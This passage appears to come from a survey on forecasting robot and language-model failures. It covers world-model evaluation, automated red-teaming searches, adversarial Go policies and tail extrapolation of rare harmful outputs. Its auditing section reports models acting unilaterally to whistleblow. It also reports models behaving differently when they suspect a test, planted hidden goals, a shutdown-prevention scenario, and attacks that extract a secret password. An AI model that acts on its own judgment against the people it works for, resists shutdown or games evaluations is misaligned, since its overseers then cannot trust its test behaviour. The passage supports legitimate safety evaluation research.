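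The test is strict about where a drop occurs. A world model that placed the bottle's drop at 100 degrees instead of 80 would appear to have missed it completely, even though it correctly predicted that turning the bottle was dangerous. The 420 results are also not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues found weak agreement on overall success too. Within each RoboTwin task, they compared the success rates of five policies in a world model with those in the simulator. The average Pearson correlation was 0.60 for the best world model and between −0.31 and 0.26 for the other six. Rerunning the simulator gave a correlation of 0.94 with the original run. Policies may be harder to tell apart on a single task than over a whole benchmark, which could partly explain why correlations elsewhere are high.

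The world models often misrepresented the cause of failure as well. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of its runs in the simulator failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing a block. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. In another case, the real robot dropped a cloth, but the robot in the generated video tried to pick up the basket instead. An engineer who watched only that video would conclude that the policy had chosen the wrong target. For the same reason, the simulated robot's reach for a banana isn't reliable evidence of how the real robot would fail until someone sees the real robot do it.

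### How both results can be true

A forecast can rank shifts perfectly and still understate every difference between them. Suppose a policy's real success rates under four shifts are 80%, 75%, 60% and 20%, and a world model predicts 42%, 40%, 34% and 18%. Each prediction is 10 points plus 0.4 times the real rate, so the Pearson correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0. But the real rate falls 40 points between the last two shifts, while the predicted rate falls only 16. If the policy needs a success rate of 50%, only the fourth shift breaks it, but all four predicted rates are below 50%.

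Averaging can also hide a boundary between success and failure. Suppose a policy always succeeds when an object is turned by 20 or 40 degrees and always fails at 60 or 80, while a world model predicts success rates of 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%. Both average 50%, so the forecast for rotation as a whole is correct. But between 40 and 60 degrees, the model predicts a fall from 55% to 45% when the actual success rate falls from 100% to 0%. Choromanski and colleagues compared averages for broad kinds of shift, while Zhang and colleagues compared neighbouring conditions on either side of a sharp drop. Veo was also not among the seven models in the boundary test, and might have done better than they did.

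A consistent error in level is easy to correct. In the first example, a few real trials would be enough to fit a line that converts predicted success rates to real ones, and a later prediction of 26% would become 40%. *ProWorld* reports such a line, with predicted rates of about 19% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time and about 84% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. But the correction works only while the line stays the same. In the study by Quevedo and colleagues, estimates were too low for the original policy and too high for the noisy ones, so a line fitted to the original policy would have made the estimates for the noisy ones worse. *Physical AI* recommends rechecking predictions against real trials whenever the policy changes, even if the simulator has not.

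A missed boundary is harder to fix because the forecast doesn't show where the boundary is. A team can use the ranking to decide which factors to test in real trials, then test each one at several sizes. Some algorithms can also choose which conditions to try next.

### Training on too few failures

World models miss failures partly because their training data contains few of them. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that demonstrations mostly show success and rarely cover what happens after a robot makes a mistake. A world model trained only on demonstrations may therefore predict success too often when a policy departs from them. For example, it might show an object jumping into the gripper before the two have touched, so that a failed grasp appears to succeed.

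In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of successful actions, for instance by loosening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. They then ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which failed. One released model, Cosmos Policy, predicted success for 79% of 484 failing sequences from one group of tasks. Its estimates separated failures from successes no better than chance.

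A possible explanation from Xu and colleagues is that a model trained on only one sequence of actions for each starting scene can fit the data without learning what different actions would have done. This would also explain some missed boundaries. When a bottle is turned a little further, the policy may grip it slightly off target, and a world model insensitive to such differences would still show the bottle rising.

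Further training on the altered actions reduced false predictions of success on those tasks from 79% to 30%. The model became better at separating failures from successes, but the share of real successes that it classed as failures rose from 31% to 38%. The improvement was smaller on two other groups of tasks and almost absent on a group of longer tasks. On the longer tasks, the model predicted failure for nearly everything both before and after the training, so it rarely predicted success wrongly, but its predictions were useless for telling which actions would work.

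Failure data also improved predictions of overall success rates. Without failures in the training data, the line in *ProWorld* would give a policy with 10% real success a predicted rate of 26%, compared with 19% when they were included. *DreamTrue* describes the same problem in a baseline model that showed failed grasps succeeding. Training on alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

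### Changes that a camera cannot see

RoboART cannot detect a change that leaves the image the same. If a box becomes heavier but looks no different, there is nothing in the image to edit, so the anomaly scores don't change and RoboART predicts the nominal success rate. Yet weight can matter a great deal, as it did in the simulated tests of Cosmos Policy described earlier.

A video world model has the same problem when it starts from an image alone. The image doesn't show whether the box is full or empty, so the model will tend to generate whatever kind of lift was typical in its training data. The video could reflect the box's actual weight only if the model had some other information about it.

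Touch sensors could provide some of that information. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that combines vision with touch. Also training it on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation between its predictions and real success from 0.60 to 0.89 over four tasks. The gain was largest for handling test tubes and blocks and smallest for a Rubik's Cube, where the correlation was already high. This comparison covered three policies over several batches of scenes, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting a change in weight. Touch readings from normal trials would also reflect only the weight before the change.

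For hidden factors, Majumdar and colleagues suggest a conventional simulator, in which an engineer can set an object's weight or friction directly. But simulated images usually look different from real ones, and the difference may be greater in conditions the robot has never encountered. A policy might fail in the simulator because of how the object looks rather than how much it weighs. Running the policy in the simulator with the normal weight first would show how much the simulated images alone reduce its success rate.

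## Automated search for conditions that cause failure

A simulator makes tests easy to run, but someone still has to choose which ones. Testing every combination of 25 factors with three settings each would take about 850 billion tests. Automated search runs the agent in a few conditions, then uses the results to choose new conditions that are more likely to cause failure. Nearly all the evidence on this method concerns agents or language models, though some searches look for rare failures under nominal conditions rather than for harmful shifts.

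### The search loop

An automated search needs a description of the conditions it may change and a failure score, such as the share of runs in which the robot fails. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated tabletop scene using 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colours of the background and reflections. An algorithm proposes a batch of scenes, runs the robot in each, and uses the scores to choose the next batch. Zhao and colleagues use batches of eight scenes and run each scene four times.

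Some proposed scenes contradict the task. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, a scene that puts the two far apart is not a fair test. The program moves the objects as little as possible to make the scene match the instruction. It also lowers the scene's score according to the size of the correction, so that the search proposes fewer such scenes.

The last step is to repeat the tests that found failures, because a search that tries many conditions a few times each will flag some by chance. If a robot's true failure rate is 25% in each of 1,000 scenes, it will fail at least three of four runs in about 51 of them. New runs rule out most of these chance results, and trials on a real robot can show which failures occur only in the simulator.

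The simplest way to propose conditions is to draw them at random. If an agent fails in one of every 10,000 conditions, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests. At one minute per test, a robot would have to run nonstop for about three weeks to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

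In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues reduced the number of tests needed to find failures by training a model to predict where an agent would fail. They tested agents that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing from random starting poses, counting a wall collision or a fall as a failure. After a little under 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 300,000 random tests would have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

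The predictor was a neural network that estimated the chance of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. To search, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

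In the median case, this took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. With the time needed to train the predictor included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was simpler and also helped with the humanoid, but for one agent none of those conditions caused a failure again.

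The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues also drew all their test conditions from the training distribution. Their efficiency gains therefore apply to rare failures under training conditions, and the predictor might miss failures caused by a shift unlike anything in training.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

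The share of failures in a search does not show how often the agent will fail in use, because the search chose difficult conditions on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test. If *cₜ* is 1 when test *t* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) Σ *cₜ* × *p*(*xₜ*)/*q*(*xₜ*),

where *p*(*xₜ*) is how common the test's condition is in use and *q*(*xₜ*) is how often the search chooses it.

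Suppose a delivery robot meets a wet floor on 1% of its trips, and a team runs half of its 1,000 tests on wet floors. Each wet test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails 50 wet tests and no dry ones, its estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. A thousand random trips would have included only about ten wet floors and perhaps one failure.

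The team can use the same tests to forecast the effect of some shifts. If the robot moves to a building where it will encounter wet floors on 5% of its trips, each wet test gets a weight of 0.1 and the estimate rises to 0.5%. This forecast assumes that the wet floors there are equally slippery and that the team knows how common they are.

A single failure in a condition that the search rarely chooses can change the estimate a lot. One failure on a dry floor would add about 0.2 percentage points, tripling the original estimate. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the search oversamples each condition in proportion to the square root of its chance of causing a failure. If a wet floor is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as a dry one, the search should oversample it ten times as much.

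The table shows how many episodes their experiments needed. The first-failure figures are medians over five agents. The rate figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
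| Driving, failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Automated search saves much less testing when estimating the failure rate than when looking for a single failure, because the estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, while the search can stop at the easiest one to find. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, which is a reason to extrapolate from milder results instead.

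### Adversaries that look for likely accidents

Some failures require a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing searches for these failures with a reinforcement-learning adversary that controls disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and other vehicles. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that such an adversary can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the wrong lane too late for anyone to avoid it. They therefore reward the adversary for finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.

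The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the method adds their logarithms. Suppose a drone would crash after either three independent gusts, each with a 10% chance, or one sensor fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The three gusts together have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the adversary should choose them.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft. They counted near mid-air collisions as failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Much of the simulator's internal state was hidden, so the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting each disturbance directly.

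They also ran the prototype alongside the older system, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only the prototype failed. A robotics team could compare two versions of a policy in the same way to find conditions in which an update made the policy worse. But the method uses a model of the disturbances to estimate which failures are likely. If pilots or weather differ in a new region, the most likely accident in the simulator may not be the most likely one there.

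### Keeping failures that differ

A search that looks only for the highest failure score may find the same weakness repeatedly. Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive of failures that differ in some chosen way. Zhao and colleagues sort scenes by the policy's embedding of them, which RoboART also uses. They compress each embedding to two numbers, which place the scene in one of 10,000 grid cells.

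Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero. A scene's score is the amount by which its failure rate exceeds the threshold, and the threshold then rises by a tenth of that amount. If the robot fails 75% of its runs in each of three scenes from the same cell, the first scores 0.75, the second 0.675 and the third about 0.61. As the score for one kind of failure falls, the search tries other kinds.

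In simulated tests with three robot models, this method found more varied scenes than random sampling or a search that optimized only for failure rate. Zhao and colleagues then retrained the robots on their own successful runs in those scenes. This made the robots more robust than retraining on scenes from the other two methods.

The search gives a failure score of zero to any scene in which all four runs fail, because retraining needs at least one success to imitate. A forecaster who used the search unchanged would therefore discard the shifts that do the most damage.

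### Deforming objects until a robot fails

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. The object's surface is represented as a mesh of triangles. A person or a vision-language model chooses some points to move and others to hold still, and the program bends the surface smoothly between them. The search tries random movements of the movable points and runs the policy on each new shape in a simulator, from many starting poses. It then copies the shapes on which the policy did worst, moves a random subset of their movable points, and repeats the process.

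In one test, a grasp-planning program had to pick up 22 household objects. The search found deformed versions of these objects that lowered the program's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the originals. Random deformations of the same selected points lowered it by 65%, so the search was only modestly better than random sampling. Failures were common among deformed objects, whereas the humanoid fell so rarely that a good search saved thousands of episodes for each fall it found.

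Goel and colleagues also 3D-printed two deformed versions of a plug and had a real robot arm try to insert each one 40 times. The table compares the success rates in simulation and on the real robot.

| Plug | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% |
| First deformed version | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second deformed version | 45% | 55% |

The simulator's predictions for the two deformed plugs were off by about six percentage points on average, which is within the noise of 40 trials. In a separate grasping test, deformation lowered real success from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials of each deformed object. All four printed shapes greatly reduced real success, but Goel and colleagues report no real trials of deformed shapes that the simulator had rated harmless, so their results don't show how many harmful shapes it would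 miss.

Retraining in simulation on the first deformed plug raised the real-world success rate with that plug from 22.5% to 90%, and retraining on the second plug raised its rate from 55% to 82.5%. But retraining on the first plug also lowered the simulated success rate with the original plug from 96% to 87.5%, so a team should retest under the original conditions after fixing a failure.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

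In a game, the opponent is part of an agent's environment, so an unfamiliar strategy is a distribution shift. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to exploit it. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network for its reply to a position but could not see its weights. They started against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they improved.

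The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to lose a large ring of its own stones. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo using enough look-ahead search to play at a superhuman level, and training it took less than 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

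Amateurs could beat both adversaries. The second adversary's strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it. A forecaster who relied on KataGo's record against strong players would have missed this weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one of these, KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original adversary no longer won any games. But after more training against the defended program, that adversary won 92% of games, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games with a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

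For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had practised against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the program looked further ahead. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but a ring attack still won 78% of games.

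The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But success against old attacks poorly predicted success against new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring attack, so a forecaster who expected the defended programs to lose to another variant would have been right about all three defences.

Training an adversary can take a lot of computation. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster alternative called MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

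### Language models as auditors

The conditions that matter for a language model are often hard to reduce to a list of numbers. With Petri, a tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher instead writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. A language model called the auditor fills in the details, simulates users and software tools, and converses with the model under test. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for problems such as deception.

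Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 of these instructions. It also used Petri to vary one factor at a time in stories where a model working for a fictional company discovers wrongdoing. The models tried to report the wrongdoing much less often when they weren't explicitly given freedom to act on their own, and less often when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, which few people would have thought to list as a trigger for whistleblowing.

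*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. The tool generates many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them and scores each from 1 to 10. The researchers tested it by giving ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly and comparing them with ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from their ordinary versions. The exception was a model told to promote itself, because the ordinary version promoted itself about as often.

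Finding a behaviour is harder without a description of it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts to confirm them. VentureBeat reported that the agent struggled with subtle behaviours and ones that were difficult to elicit. Another agent, which could also examine training data and the network's internal workings, found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many such agents raised this to 42%. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally.

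The judges agree fairly well with people. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was closest for transcripts that showed the behaviour very clearly or hardly at all. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of those two models.

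The choice of auditor can matter more than the choice of judge. In one test, a model had instructions to become peppier as a conversation went on. With most auditors, its average score was about six points higher than the ordinary model's, but with GPT-5 as the auditor the difference was only one point. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor was poor at drawing out the behaviour.

These tools are now in regular use. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 starting instructions.

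### How a search can mislead

A search that finds no failures may have been too weak to find them. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the intermediate programs seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the ninth adversary later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck on weak strategies, and that the three programs were no more robust than the final program.

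A search also cannot find failures outside the space it is given. The 25 numbers that describe the tabletop leave out an object's weight, its friction and the wording of the instruction, so searching over them would not find the failures that heavier objects caused in the tests described earlier. Petri's auditor can invent details, but people still choose the situations it starts from. Hazard analysis can suggest parameters to add, but each one makes the space larger and harder to cover.

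Simulator errors are a particular problem because a search looks for any failure in the simulator, whether or not it would also happen in reality. Suppose a simulator is right about 99% of conditions, including the 0.1% in which the robot really fails, and wrongly shows failure in the other 1%. A search that finds both kinds of failure equally easily will return about ten false failures for every real one.

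Other failures are real but would never occur in deployment, or occur only because the agent recognizes a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a language model judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. The judge chose wrongly 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real code, tools and system instructions raised the error rate to 32.8%. A judge that could not tell the transcripts apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

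The added realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming tasks in these audits. But models may behave better when they suspect a test, so developers try to make tests less obvious. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), rewriting the starting instructions and filtering out implausible messages made Claude models show awareness of being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own, apparently because they missed opportunities that the rewriting had made less prominent.

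More realistic materials cannot make every scenario believable. When Kissane and colleagues tested a story in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never took it for real, even with real materials. Rewriting the story in more detail raised the share of cases the judge took for real to 15%, and adding the materials to the rewritten story raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to take real users' harmful conversations for tests than their ordinary ones, so a model may also treat an unusual situation in deployment as a test.

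## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand prompts, but after release it may receive billions. If one prompt in a million causes a serious failure, testers will probably miss it, but users will almost certainly encounter it. An automated search might find such a prompt, but the developers would still need to know how often similar ones will come up. Tail extrapolation estimates this by scoring how near each test input came to causing a failure, then using the highest scores to predict how bad the worst input will be among many more of the same kind. It therefore forecasts the effect of heavier use, not of a shift to new conditions. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models answering single prompts, though one experiment used an agent that moves around a small grid.

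### Measuring close calls

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed this method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*.

Testing each prompt once gives little information about *p*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model chose the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, although importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to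 20 times fewer. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words.

They convert each probability to a score,

−log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit. They rank the test prompts by score, plot the ten highest against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

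Suppose that among 1,000 test inputs the highest score is −1 (a *p* of about 7%) and the tenth highest is −2. One input in 1,000 reached −1 and one in 100 reached −2, so a line through these two points rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in inputs. The forecast for the highest score among *n* inputs is log₁₀(*n*) − 4.

| Number of inputs | Forecast highest score | Forecast highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
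| 1,000 | −1 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 87% |

No test input was likely to cause a failure, but the forecast is that one in a million will usually cause one.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives the reason to expect a line. For many kinds of data, the largest of *n* values follows one of three standard distributions as *n* grows. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training. This argument is informal, and the main support for the line is the accuracy of its predictions.

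The same line can forecast the share of prompts above any chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure across all prompts. That chance can be high even if no single prompt looks dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make each forecast, then compared it with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions.

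The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when using 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and in a safety test it is better for a forecast to be too high than too low.

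A second experiment was closer to the use of a model as an agent. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical or sales assistant. They used these prompts while asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for example resisting a shutdown. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights an average error of 0.05 in forecasting the highest probability of the misaligned answer, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But that average includes questions on which the test had already revealed the problem. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The line was therefore less accurate, and had a smaller advantage, in the cases where a forecast is most needed.

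The forecasts also helped choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

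None of these tests extended the line by more than a factor of 1,000. Using a thousand test prompts to predict failures across a billion prompts in use would mean extending it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues had only simulated deployments to check their predictions against, but developers have begun comparing predicted rates of bad behaviour with rates observed after release.

### When the tail bends

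The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight beyond the test data. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and you couldn't predict that drop from readings taken above it. In the invented example, if no input could score above −0.5, the highest *p* among a million inputs would be at most 19%, not 87%. If the scores instead began to gain two points per tenfold increase in the number of inputs, the highest *p* would be over 99%.

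Schwarzer and Niekum scored real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, by the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would begin its response with an offensive word. They always forecast for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so adding a fixed safety margin could not have corrected both errors. The scores may level off near an upper limit, but the results varied too much to confirm this.

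The forecast depends partly on luck, even if the tail is perfectly straight. If the highest score in the example had been −1.5 instead of −1, the line would gain only half a point per tenfold increase, and the forecast for a million inputs would fall from 87% to 37%. The highest of 1,000 scores on such a tail has a standard deviation of about 0.56, so a half-point difference would not be unusual. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it vary less by chance. Using more than ten would reduce the variation further, but the additional scores are less extreme and may not follow the same line.

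### When the test misses a kind of input

The forecast also assumes that the test set contains every kind of input that matters. The line in the example predicts that about one input in a million will have a *p* above 87%. Suppose that one input in 20,000 belongs to a special kind, such as requests disguised as poems, that causes failure 99% of the time. A test set of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, the line will look the same, but a million inputs would include about 50 of them.

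Dangerous inputs can look ordinary. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the tested models' safeguards. One rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close to the truth. This was an easy test because the random split put versions of the same requests in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

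A related method has a similar weakness. In *Predicting rare LLM failures*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a version of itself that no longer refuses harmful requests. They use enough of the unsafe version to make compliance common, measure how often the blend complies, and extrapolate to the original model alone. In their tests, this could identify prompts that would occasionally get the original model to comply, with up to 30 times fewer samples than testing it directly. In a reader's hypothetical example, the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million times and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe version says only "numbskull". The extrapolation would predict one insult in a million, but the real rate is eleven in a million.

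### Eleven forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the line on eleven unmodified models (six sizes of Qwen3 and five of Google's Gemma 3). They used 85,601 WildChat prompts that the dataset's moderation data marked as toxic, and again scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 44 randomly chosen prompts, forecast the highest score in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each set size.

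For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the Gemma models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the second smallest and 246 for the largest.

These results do not contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who measured other behaviours and used test sets of at least 100 prompts. But the results mean a team can't assume that when the line is wrong, it will overestimate the risk.

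### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They collect many sets of inputs and randomly split each into a small test set and a larger set that represents deployment. They fit the line to the test set, forecast the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error. Each training step uses new splits so that the model doesn't just adapt to one split.

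A model could also make a forecast accurate by becoming riskier. If the forecast is too low, raising the test scores would bring it closer to the truth. In an early version without protection against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would increase a score.

In one of the two main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 prompts nearly always contained at least one. On passwords held out from training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and the typical error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Training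 the model directly to keep the password secret improved the forecast less than sixfold.

The other main experiment used an agent that crossed a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually had none. The risk score was the difference between the reward for the best possible route and the agent's expected reward. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it 15-fold. Training for forecastability did better only after a further step corrected each method's forecasts using the training layouts. The reduction was then 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

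Much of the improvement in the forecasts came from making the models safer. In the password game, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the improved forecasts were for a failure that would practically never happen. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a version that limits how far the scores can move, for developers who want to keep their model nearly unchanged. This version reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts.

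Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on the WildChat prompts failed because the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, although the forecasts became much more accurate. They do not count those runs as evidence. A model may also lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model, which leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before training and in none afterwards.

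### Shifts that nobody anticipated

All these forecasts concern rare cases among the kinds of input developers expect. Jones and colleagues write that they "do not study distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment queries". *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates from a few attempts per prompt to many, and it also warns that a distribution shift may change all of its extrapolations.

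Schwarzer and Niekum tested one shift in the password game by putting only the mildest kind of prompt in the test set and only other kinds in the deployment set. This raised the squared error of the original model's forecast from about 3 to 14, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training reduced the error about 59-fold, but the training data had the same split, so the model had already been trained on the kinds of prompt in the deployment set. Schwarzer and Niekum state that the experiment "does not test an unforeseen shift".

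They also prove that a small overall difference between test and deployment inputs does not guarantee a small error. If two in every million inputs are of a far more dangerous kind, standard measures of that difference can be close to zero, yet a million inputs have an 86% chance of including at least one of that kind.

A team can allow for some kinds of shift if it can put an upper bound on how much more common risky inputs will become. Suppose it is confident that inputs above any high score will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test. If it expects one million inputs, it can then forecast the worst of ten million instead, which raises the forecast in the example from 87% to 95%. The team can't estimate the factor of ten from the test data, so it has to rely on knowledge of the new setting.

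For a robot, the score could measure near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) extrapolates from near misses to crashes using the time left before two vehicles would collide, where zero means a crash. For the forest drone described earlier, the closest distance to a tree could be used in the same way. A team could fly the drone many times at each wind speed on its list of shifts and extend a separate line for each speed, though none of the studies cited here tried this. The lines might predict rare crashes at those wind speeds, but they wouldn't predict the effect of fog if nobody had flown the drone in fog.

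## Asking language models for the forecast

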